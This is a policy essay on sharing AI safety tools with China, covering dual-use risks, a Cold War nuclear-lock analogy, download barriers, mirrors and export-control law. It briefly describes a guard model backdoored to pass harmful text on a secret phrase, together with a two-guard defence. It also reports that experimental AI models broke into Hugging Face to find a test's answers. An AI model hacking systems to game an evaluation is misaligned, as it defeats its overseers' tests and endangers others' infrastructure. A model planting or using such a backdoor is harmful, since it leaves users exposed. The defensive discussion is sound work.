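Some safety methods can serve other ends without modification. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings serve as the reward, works equally well whether the raters favour respect for individual freedom or loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. Other tools need some adaptation. An evaluation of a model's hacking ability consists of tasks and a way of scoring them, and a developer can use both to train a model to hack better. Research can also have unplanned results. People study the inner workings of models mainly to check that they are safe, but a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient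 designs. Such findings are especially useful to Chinese developers, because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

A tool that only improves safety may still worry a rival. Elmgren compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which might help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". A government that considers its AI reliable is more likely to use it in weapons or power grids. This makes the government a stronger competitor, and if the AI is only a little safer than before, the AI can still start a military crisis or cause an accident that spreads beyond China.

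An obvious reply is that Chinese researchers are good enough to discover most of these methods themselves. Elmgren partly accepts this but answers that even a few months' delay could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This is a serious point, since most estimates put the whole American lead at less than a year. But it applies only to things that would otherwise stay secret, so withholding a guard model gains nothing if Alibaba already publishes a better one.

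#### Which kinds of work carry the most risk

Bucknall and colleagues sort safety work by how dangerous it is to do with a rival. They ask whether the work could advance the state of the art in AI, whether it could help the rival more than oneself, whether it could expose other secrets (such as weak points in a power grid), and whether it gives someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They apply these four tests to four areas of research.

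| Area | Example | Main dangers | Where the danger is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner hides a backdoor | Claims about facts that both sides already know |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government bends the standard to its own advantage | Writing down methods that both sides already use |
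| Infrastructure | Test software or a shared computing centre | General-purpose tools speed up other AI work; a partner tampers with them | High-level test frameworks such as Inspect |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance also improve it; tests reveal secrets | Tests for false or biased content |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation, though they don't advise against the latter two. For open safety tools, the differences within each area matter more than this ranking. Inspect belongs to infrastructure, one of the harder areas, but they think it probably exposes no sensitive information. They say the same of Project Moonshot, a Singaporean test kit unconnected with the company Moonshot AI. They also see less danger in jointly testing the systems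 that monitor a model than in jointly testing the model itself. The main danger comes from a small part of the field, namely tests of hacking or weapons skills and techniques for getting the most out of a model on such tests.

Their analysis concerns partners who work together, and publication carries different risks. An outsider has less opportunity to tamper with a finished tool than a partner who helps to build it. But a publisher cannot take a file back from someone who misuses it, whereas a partner who misuses shared resources can lose access to them. A sensible policy would therefore withhold only a short list of tools and allow the release of most guard models, ordinary test software and harmless datasets.

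### Treat safety as a common good

In economics, a public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. A lighthouse is the standard example, and a freely downloadable classifier comes close. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how far the idea fits AI safety as a whole, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The group includes researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

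Leading scientists in China and the West have given the idea some credibility. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes a meeting in Venice that brought together Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China, Yoshua Bengio from Canada, and Stuart Russell, who works in California. Gardels compares the meeting to the 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell addressed readers as human beings rather than citizens of one bloc.

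Chinese President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He described China as a provider of "international public goods relating to AI" and called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. He also said that AI must not erode countries' distinct cultures, and he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American restrictions on technology.

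Xi listed the Global AI Governance Initiative among China's contributions. The 2023 policy paper supports open-sourcing AI technology, but it also asks suppliers of AI products to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. Together, these positions would let a safety tool cross borders freely and let the receiving country decide what the tool should detect. Guard models with a replaceable hazard taxonomy suit this arrangement well.

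South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI* (2026) presents Xi's attendance in person as a sign that AI has become part of China's wider geopolitical strategy. His promises support that reading. They included 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, application centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. A new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai accompanied them. The speech shows that China wants to supply AI to other countries, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Chinese companies will adopt safety practices from abroad.

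Each country would prefer that another pay for a public good, so people who see safety as one tend to want joint institutions and funding. Those who favour simple publication expect a company or government to find the work worth funding alone. The two groups can also disagree about what counts as success. If a Chinese company installs an American classifier and replaces its categories with political ones, the tool has spread as the Chinese policy papers intend, but its American publisher may not consider that a gain in safety.

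### The nuclear locks

Much of this argument draws on one Cold War example. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps anyone without an authorised code from using a nuclear weapon. American engineers developed it around 1960, largely because of worries about weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe, and President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962. The Soviet Union faced the same dangers of theft and of officers acting without orders. The United States had a selfish reason to help, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

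The United States shared fairly little, and Soviet engineers still had to build their own locks. Bucknall and colleagues describe what was shared as the basic designs of early PALs, which were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Some of the information was not confidential. In December 1962 John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium in Michigan, partly for the benefit of Soviet listeners.

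This part of the story supports the case for publishing. The leader acted alone and demanded nothing in return, and a description was enough to convey the idea. But this was more like publishing a research paper than releasing finished software, and the United States kept its codes, detailed circuits and weapon designs secret, as supporters of holding back would advise. According to Elmgren, earlier contact between the two sides was also important to the success, which strengthens the case for negotiation.

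Later transfers were harder. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, studied why American help with nuclear safety succeeded in some cases and failed in others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the study and highlights two factors, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A short description isn't enough for a complex device. Engineers have to work together and answer each other's questions, and every answer may reveal something about the weapon. American and Russian laboratories managed this in a warhead safety and security programme from 1994 to 2005. They agreed on security rules beforehand and concentrated on procedures and general techniques rather than particular designs.

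China also seemed a good candidate. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that after the political opening of the 1970s, China was a latecomer to nuclear technology and eager to learn, while the United States led in every branch and was eager to work with it. In 1994, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange on topics such as storing and monitoring nuclear material. It ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China in the Cox Report of stealing American weapon designs. The United States never shared PALs with China. Elmgren attributes this largely to a lack of earlier engagement, even though circumstances otherwise favoured sharing.

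Contact between experts has proved more durable than contact between governments. The American non-profit NTI reports that strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security, ten years after the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing. Specialists from both countries still met there in July 2026, as part of a series of unofficial meetings that began in 2018.

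In Pakistan's case, part of the obstacle was American officials' worry that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, raising the overall danger. This is Elmgren's objection about seatbelts and brakes in its original setting. Pakistani officials suspected that American-made locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. An openly published design would have eased that suspicion but not the American worry about readiness.

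If complexity matters as much for AI as it did for warheads, publication should work best for tools that outsiders can run by following the instructions, such as a guard model or a test harness. It should work less well for interpretability, where much of the skill lies in judging what a feature means. It should work worst for safeguards that developers have built deep into a secret model, because people would need to talk to each other to share them.

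### When a leader gains by sharing

The United States gave up almost nothing by sharing the locks. In their working paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model of two states, one ahead of the other, to work out when the leader should share something at some loss to itself. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

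In each period, either state may spend 1 unit on research. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and, independently, an accident with probability φ, in which each state loses λ. The leader receives α in every later period from a discovery that only it has. When both states have the discovery, each receives α/2. With probability θ, the leader's next discovery is "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains τ in each period and the other state loses κ. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now.

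The leader and the laggard can agree that the laggard will do no research and the leader will hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. This keeps the leader the same number of discoveries ahead. If either cheats, the sharing stops and the race resumes. If both keep to the agreement, the leader is certain to win and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tried.

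Either side may still prefer to race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning to keep racing. At three or more, the leader stops sharing. These results are for ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, φλ (the expected cost of accidents per period of research) = 0.25, τ = 1, κ = 4 and δ = 0.95.

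If the leader withholds one discovery, it keeps an extra α/2 = 0.45 in each period, worth 0.45/(1 − 0.95) = 9 at today's value. But it must then bear the laggard's accidents and the risk of losing the race. Defeat would reduce its payoff by τ + κ = 5 per period, or 100 in total, valued at the moment of defeat. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only when the leader is far enough ahead that it is unlikely to lose. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce κ from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because defeat is no longer bad enough to justify sharing.

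They call this the "Goldilocks effect", because preventing a race requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. It appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the breakthrough matters a great deal. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large lead is enough to prevent a race, because a distant laggard either accepts the bargain or gives up on its own. If they are worth too much, no gap will prevent a race.

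Paying the laggard to stop works in some versions of the model, but it can fail because the leader's advantage then grows with every discovery until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses at the start. Under a sharing agreement, the gap stays constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race again. For some parameter values, the agreement holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard does secret research, or if the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered.

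Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on the spread of weapons. Countries that were close to building a bomb objected, and won a clause promising them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have. The evidence for the bargain is more mixed than these figures suggest. At least one scholar denies that the treaty was such a trade, and some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

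All this supports selective sharing under an agreement much more than open release. A company that posts a tool for everyone gets no promise in return and cannot cut off a particular country that misbehaves. The model also leaves out spending on safety itself. But a publisher can make a simpler calculation with similar terms. Suppose a rival deploys n₀ systems without a safety tool and n₁ with it, while the chance of a serious accident in each system falls from φ₀ to φ₁. Let λ be the harm to the publisher from each accident, and c the cost to it of whatever competitive help the tool gives the rival. Publishing pays if

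λ(n₀φ₀ − n₁φ₁) > c.

If the tool halves the risk of each system but the rival deploys three times as many, accidents rise by half and the publisher loses even if c is zero. If deployment grows by only 20%, accidents fall by 40%. If the rival ignores the tool, nothing changes. The number of deployments may also depend on the state of the race. A companion model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, finds that the lagging state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A tool that helped it catch up could lead it to use the technology sooner.

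### Where the views disagree about facts

Nobody has measured these quantities directly, but evidence exists on narrower questions that would favour one policy over another.

1. Can developers in China obtain the files? The case for publishing assumes that a public file is within everyone's reach, which national firewalls and gated downloads may prevent.
2. Does export-control law leave publishers free to release their tools? If a company needs a licence or fears prosecution, it has to deal with a government after all.
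3. Do Chinese and American developers use each other's tools? A download is weak evidence, because a company may want a tool only for comparison with its own.
4. How much do American and Chinese classifiers agree about what is harmful? A common good needs a shared core, such as help with biological weapons, beneath the differences of law.
5. How often do people use the tools for censorship or attack? Frequent serious misuse would strengthen the case for holding some back.
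6. Do the tools reduce catastrophic risk at the developers whose models could cause it? If they mostly catch insults and adult content, commitments between governments matter more.
7. Can small developers and poorer countries put the tools to work? These are the users whom negotiators are least likely to reach, and for whom a free download might make the most difference.
8. Do widely used tools turn into informal standards? If they do, a publisher gains influence without a treaty, and a rival government has a reason to promote tools of its own.
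9. What have official talks achieved, and how quickly? Publication can look effective simply because diplomacy has produced little, or weak because a single agreement bound developers that had ignored every free tool.

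## Whether the files reach developers in China

People in China can probably obtain nearly any published safety tool, but the effort required varies widely. If an American company publishes a guard model on Hugging Face, a developer in Beijing has to get the file past China's national firewall, may need the publisher's approval, and needs some reason to trust the copy that arrives. A researcher with a university connection may hardly notice the firewall, while a hobbyist may depend on a copy that a stranger uploaded.

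### The block on Hugging Face

Since 2023, most people in mainland China have needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, to reach Hugging Face. Measurements from GFWeb, a system that university researchers built to track China's firewall, date the first block to May 7, 2023 (Rest of World, 2024). L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that access soon returned. It failed again by September 12 at the latest. That October, a company spokesperson said there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now", Matsakis (2023) reported in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*.

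Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know why Hugging Face was blocked. L-Squared's best guess is the country's rules on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. They require public services to follow existing controls on online speech, and some services must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Hugging Face let anyone try models that had not been assessed or registered. The lasting block began about four weeks after the rules took effect, which fits this explanation, but the brief block in May came before them. The authorities may also have wanted to push developers towards Chinese hubs. Neither motive involves safety tools, which were blocked along with the rest of the site.

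There is less evidence for late 2026. By March, users in a forum thread titled *Hf.space has been blocked in China* were reporting that they could no longer reach the separate address where Hugging Face hosts demonstrations. Voidly, a website that tracks blocking, describes access to the main site from the mainland as frequently unreliable, but the description is undated and not based on a recent check. The block probably continues and may be stricter on some networks than others.

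Businesses and universities can usually use a VPN legally. Individuals take a risk: L-Squared mentions a programmer who had three years' salary confiscated after using one. The block could also affect companies that can easily get round it, because draft security requirements from 2023 would have barred consumer chatbots from training on information that China blocks, including datasets hosted on Hugging Face. Under such a rule, a company's engineers could download an American safety dataset but could not lawfully train their chatbot on it.

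Test programs such as Inspect and garak are mostly code, and their developers publish them on GitHub, which has been easier to reach from China. The site was unreachable without a VPN for a few days in October 2023 and then came back. Interconnect's *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI* argues that China tolerates GitHub because its software industry could hardly function without it, and notes that the connection is often poor. A poor connection is a nuisance for downloading a few megabytes of code and a much bigger problem for model weights. Llama Guard 4 takes up about 24 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, so downloading it at one megabyte per second takes nearly seven hours. The smallest Qwen3Guard takes about 20 minutes at the same speed.

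### Mirrors and Chinese hubs

The simplest way round the block is a mirror, a server that passes on or stores copies of another site's files. HF-Mirror, whose operators describe it as a public-interest project for developers in China, copies the layout of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's download software looks up the site's address in a setting called HF_ENDPOINT. A developer who changes that setting to the mirror's address can run the same program, and every request goes to the mirror. This works for most files, but some datasets come with their own download scripts. Tencent Cloud's *Huggingface国内开源镜像* explains that the developer has to edit the addresses in those scripts by hand.

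Other software does the switching for the user. *Download Sources* describes how Xinference, a program for running models, downloads them from Alibaba's model hub, ModelScope, when it detects that the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, so the user doesn't have to know that Hugging Face is blocked. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets* describes a similar option that a programmer can set for each download. These features only help with tools that are already on ModelScope, so a Chinese developer browsing there may never come across a guard model that its American publisher put only on Hugging Face.

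It is hard to say how much is missing from the Chinese hubs. In 2023, L-Squared searched for "Llama" on Gitee, the largest Chinese code host, and got about 200 results, against more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. ModelScope had just over 1,000 models at the time. *The problem* (2026), an article from CNCF, a foundation that supports cloud software, puts ModelScope at over 10,000 models by April 2026. It also puts Hugging Face at over 1 million, but the real number was already more than twice that. The ModelScope figure may be just as dated. L-Squared also noticed that Chinese companies were reluctant to upload to competitors' hubs, which left gaps in each.

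Anyone who has a file can upload it again under another name, and a Chinese company with an office abroad can download it there and send it back to China. If the tool is openly licensed, the licence permits both.

### Gates, licences and refusals

A mirror lets developers in China download files despite the firewall, but they still need approval from Hugging Face for gated files. HF-Mirror doesn't accept log-ins, so a user must first reach the real Hugging Face, apply, wait for approval and copy an access token (a password for programs). The user then adds the token to the download command, which sends it to the mirror's server, run by people the user doesn't know.

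According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, publishers can approve access requests by hand or with a program, and applicants they reject cannot apply again. Applications typically state the person's employer and country, which publishers can check against American sanctions lists.

Meta has refused several applicants in China access to its models, though the known cases do not involve safety tools. In a discussion titled *中国区的账号, 都会被拒绝?* ("Are all accounts from the China region refused?"), HLearning and other users compared rejections for Llama 3. At least three more people complained about being refused SAM 3 or its successor, Meta models that find and outline objects in pictures. An independent developer of 3D graphics, liangzi001, wrote *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*. In *reset of SAM 3.1 access request*, stone0218, who works for a media company in Chongqing,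 promised to obey trade controls. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart gave Harbin Institute of Technology as an affiliation. The US government put that university on its Entity List in 2020, which restricts exports to named organisations. Sanctions screening could therefore explain that refusal, but probably not the other two.

None of the three mentions being given a reason, and people who get approved rarely write about it. Meta also refuses applicants elsewhere. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a user who appears to be in France describes being refused in less than 30 seconds, presumably by software, and switching to a Qwen model. The complaints suggest that a Chinese address hurts an application to Meta, but they don't establish that Meta has a rule against Chinese applicants.

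There seems to be no public record of Meta refusing a Chinese applicant access to Llama Guard itself. The closest case is a complaint titled *request still in "pending* (ZeroWw, 2024), about an unanswered application for Llama Guard 3, from someone who didn't name their country. But Meta controls access to Llama Guard in the same way as access to Llama 3, so a Chinese company planning to build Llama Guard into a product would have to allow for a refusal.

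A refusal may not keep applicants from getting the file for long. In the Llama 3 discussion, one user offered copies from a personal page, and another advised applicants to delete their requests and pick a different country. Meta's Llama licences allow redistribution if the licence goes with the files, so a re-upload needn't break the terms. A careful company would still avoid giving a false country, since that could break them.

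The licence can exclude a developer who already has the file. Under Meta's Llama licences, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission. That catches few firms in the world, but Tencent is one of them. The terms for Llama 4, which also cover Llama Guard 4, withhold the rights to its image-reading models from companies based in the European Union. China has no such exclusion. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences contain neither kind of clause, and a developer in Beijing has the same rights under them as one in Seattle. (American export law applies separately, whatever the licence allows.)

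Hosted services are the least accessible to developers in China. In July 2024 OpenAI cut off access from China to its API, which developers there had been building on, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier through the same API. A company can suddenly close a hosted classifier to a whole country, but people who have already downloaded a guard model keep it.

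### Publishing on several hubs at once

Chinese developers usually release their models where foreign users can download them without a VPN, an application for access or a mirror site. For example, Tencent put the weights of Hy4 preview, a model with 770 billion parameters, on Hugging Face and three Chinese hosts (ModelScope, GitCode and CNB) under the Apache licence. Alibaba's Qwen team put Qwen3Guard on both Hugging Face and ModelScope.

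So Western developers can now get Chinese files more easily than Chinese developers can get Western ones. American publishers could fix most of this with little effort by uploading their guard models and datasets to ModelScope. Chinese users would then get the files and updates from an account the publisher controls, rather than relying on volunteers to copy the latest version. A publisher worried about American export law might hesitate to send a file directly to a Chinese server, even if it had already made the file public.

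### What download counts measure

Nobody appears to have published download counts that compare guard models across Hugging Face and the Chinese hubs, so their relative reach is unknown. The available figures cover models of every kind. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face by August 2026. For the year to August 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues put Chinese developers' share at 17.1%, slightly ahead of American developers' 15.8%. In *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, 赖 (2026) says Chinese companies developed 41% of the models on Hugging Face, which looks like a misreading of the same download statistic.

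These figures show where the models came from, but not where the people downloading them live. They are also a poor measure of how many people download the models. CNCF gives the example of a team with 200 machines that each need a copy of a 130-gigabyte model. If every machine downloads its own copy, the team accounts for 200 downloads and 26 terabytes of traffic. If ten hobbyists also download the model once each, the team still accounts for 95% of the 210 downloads. Automated software tests can also inflate the count by downloading a model again on every run.

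Download counts also miss users in other ways. A company may download a guard model once, store it on an internal server and run it on the messages of millions of customers. If a mirror keeps its own copy, Hugging Face may record one request even though a thousand people in China received the file. The Hugging Face count for an American guard model therefore probably understates how many people in China use it, by an amount that nobody can calculate.

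### Whether to trust the file

A file can change or fall out of date at each extra step between publisher and user. An old copy of a guard model still works, but it may let through attacks that newer versions block.

A checksum can reveal accidental damage and some kinds of tampering. The publisher computes it by running the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces any file to a string of 256 bits. Changing even one byte of the file changes the checksum, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same one. A developer in Beijing can compute the checksum of a mirrored copy and compare it with the publisher's. The developer needs to get the publisher's checksum from somewhere other than the mirror, because anyone who replaces the file there could also replace the checksum beside it.

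DjB314's *RapidOCR model mirror* is an example of careful volunteer work in the opposite direction, copying text-recognition models from ModelScope to Hugging Face. Unlike many re-uploads, it copies only the original developers' numbered releases, states which one it holds, and provides checksums for verifying the 302 files.

Some model files can harm the computer that opens them, because older formats may contain code that runs on loading. Creative Collaboration's *Hugging Face and ClawHub compromised with hundreds of malicious AI models* (2026) reports that attackers planted large numbers of these malicious files. The report is second-hand, but the method is well known. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their descriptions, so loading a safetensors file runs no code.

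A matching checksum proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but it cannot rule out a backdoor that the publisher hid in a guard model's weights. The damage would be limited because a guard only produces labels. The most likely backdoor would make the guard label harmful text as safe whenever a secret phrase appeared.

A developer can protect against this by running two guards from unrelated publishers, say one American and one Chinese, and blocking whatever either flags. An attacker would then have to corrupt both. Using two guards also produces more false alarms. If each guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

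### Dependence on one hub

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. They could instead have targeted the models that much of the industry downloads. Hugging Face acknowledged in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, but it found no evidence that they had altered any public model or dataset.

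Dubach observes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding that no unauthorised software went out does not mean the intruders could not have sent any. If they had changed a popular guard model, HF-Mirror would have passed the altered file on to China, because it copies whatever the original site holds. A copy that the publisher had uploaded separately to ModelScope would have stayed intact, and anyone comparing the two checksums would have noticed the difference. Publishing on several hubs therefore makes downloads easier and also protects users in both countries.

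Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder". Chinese commentators doubt that their companies can count on equal treatment. OSChina, the company behind Gitee, called reliance on a single foreign platform a supply risk, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*. OSChina has an interest in making this argument, because it runs a competing service and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But American politics could affect the site whoever owns it. In July, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted. If a ban forced Hugging Face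 to remove them, Americans who wanted Qwen3Guard would have to get it from ModelScope or a mirror, much as developers in Beijing now get American tools.

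## How export-control law treats published safety tools

An American company usually needs no permission to upload a guard model to a Chinese hub. American export rules are especially strict for China, but they exclude software that anyone may obtain. If the company instead emails the same file to a single partner in Beijing, the rules apply, however harmless the file is.

### What counts as an export

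The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part that defines their reach, first covers nearly everything in the United States and every product of American origin anywhere, then lists exclusions.

An export is any shipment or transmission out of the country, so emailing a file abroad counts. Sharing information within the country can also count. If a researcher in California gives a foreign colleague source code or "technology" (roughly, information needed to develop, make or use a product), the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Letting the colleague read the code on a screen or explaining it aloud can be enough.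 Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign.

An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but aren't on BIS's list of controlled items are labelled EAR99. Companies can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence, but they need one if, for example, the recipient works for Chinese military intelligence or is on the Entity List. BIS added Z.ai to the Entity List in January 2025, under the company's earlier name, Zhipu.

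Under Section 734.7, "published" technology and software are not subject to the EAR. To qualify, a file must be "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The publisher can do this by posting it on a website open to everyone, putting it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference. The publisher may charge for it, provided anyone can buy it. The EAR then do not require the publisher to find out who downloads the file, even if some downloaders are on the Entity List.

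### Four ways of sharing a tool

The simplest case is a guard model that an American company posts on Hugging Face under the Apache licence, without a gate. The model is published because anyone can download it and pass it on. The exclusion covers both "software" and "technology", so it applies whichever of these the model's weights are. The company can then upload the same file to ModelScope, since the file is already outside the rules. A cautious company would post it publicly in the United States first, because a file that exists only on its own servers is not yet published.

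Gating a download makes it less certain that the tool counts as published. If the publisher approves everyone who fills in the form, this resembles a subscription open to any individual, which the regulation gives as an example of publication. If the publisher approves only some applicants, it is hard to argue that the file is available to the public. Section 734.7 doesn't mention gated downloads, so lawyers have to argue from its general wording. Meta's Llama licences permit redistribution, which strengthens the case that Llama Guard is published. An ungated copy that someone else lawfully posts strengthens it further.

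A publisher that gates a guard model to keep out sanctioned users may bring the file back under the EAR, the rules it is trying to respect, and would then have to screen applicants. This would change little for most Chinese applicants, because an ordinary guard model would probably be EAR99. But the publisher would need a licence to give the model to an applicant from Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List. If the same model were published without the gate, the EAR would not restrict that applicant's access.

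Suppose an American laboratory trains sparse autoencoders on one of its closed models and sends them privately to a laboratory in Shanghai. This is an export of unpublished files. They would probably be EAR99 too, so the American laboratory would mainly have to check who the recipient is and how it plans to use them.

Whether the EAR apply also depends on whether the sender intends to publish. The regulations exclude the results of "fundamental research" if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. They also treat a manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published when the sender gives it to a foreign co-author and means to make it public if a journal accepts it. An email from an American laboratory to one in Shanghai can therefore fall outside the rules if the two are writing a paper together, but the same email can be subject to them if the American laboratory has decided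 to keep the work secret. Researchers who voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review before publication keep the fundamental-research exclusion if they respect any resulting limits.

The Shanghai laboratory would also need the closed model's weights to use the autoencoders, and those weights would be a much more sensitive export. Google's Gemma Scope avoids both problems because its autoencoders and the Gemma models are public.

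In the last case, an American engineer helps a Chinese company install a published guard model. The EAR don't apply if the engineer only explains the public documentation, because the company could read it for itself. They do apply if the engineer describes an unpublished method for choosing thresholds or catching a new jailbreak, because technology can be released in conversation as well as in a file. For most customers, that advice would still be EAR99 and require no licence, but the American company would need one to give it to Z.ai.

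The EAR also restrict some things that Americans do, even when the files they use are exempt because they have been published. The restrictions cover support for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, and certain military-intelligence users. An American engineer who set up a guard model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency could therefore break the law even though the agency had downloaded the model legally.

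### What the exclusion leaves out

Some published software stays under the EAR. Encryption software has to meet extra conditions on its source code before BIS treats it as public, so a safety tool that includes its own encryption needs a separate check. Files that a machine can use to make a gun remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Other agencies have their own rules for military equipment and nuclear technology. These rules are unlikely to affect a classifier for hate speech, but they could affect a test of dangerous abilities if its questions or model answers contained real weapons data.

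Sanctions are a separate body of law. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, mostly under a 1977 statute on economic emergencies. They can forbid Americans to deal with a named company or with almost anyone in a given country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this statute also protects published work, through the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using the statute to control "informational materials". OFAC's rules exempt such materials if they already exist. This exemption and section 734.7 both reflect the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

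A guard model on a public page probably qualifies for the exemption, though few people are likely to have tested this in court. Work done for a particular customer is much less likely to qualify. OFAC's sanctions on Russia, for instance, cover some cloud-based services. A company could safely keep its classifier public and still violate sanctions by hosting it, or writing a custom version, for a sanctioned bank.

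### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control the weights of the most powerful models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that weights are the part of a model most worth protecting, because architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. It warned that such models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and that storing weights abroad increases the risk of theft.

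The rule created a new entry in the control list, 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the rule required a licence to send them to anyone in any country. Published weights were exempt. The rule also applied to models from other countries if they were trained on certain controlled chips, and fine-tuning a controlled model didn't exempt it.

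Guard models were nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. The largest Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters, and its parent model learned from about 36 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

or less than 2% of the threshold. Retraining it as a guard adds comparatively little. Even a company that kept such a model closed would have had nothing to fear from 4E091.

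Companies never had to comply with the rule. The compliance deadline was May 15, 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". BIS has not enforced it since. But the provision on foreign-made weights was still in the published regulations in August 2026, so a developer who looks up the EAR could easily think the control is active.

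A year after abandoning the rule, the same administration imposed much stricter controls on one company. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

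BIS had sent "is-informed" letters like this one for years, usually to tell a chip company that it needed a licence to supply a particular Chinese customer. The letters are private and take effect without the public process that normally precedes a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It also suggests that the Commerce Department chose this method because, without broader AI safety regulation, it may have few options other than secret orders to single companies.

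On June 26 Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department withdrew the order on June 30, and Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre included the withdrawal in its weekly bulletin for Chinese exporters.

### Whether using a model is an export

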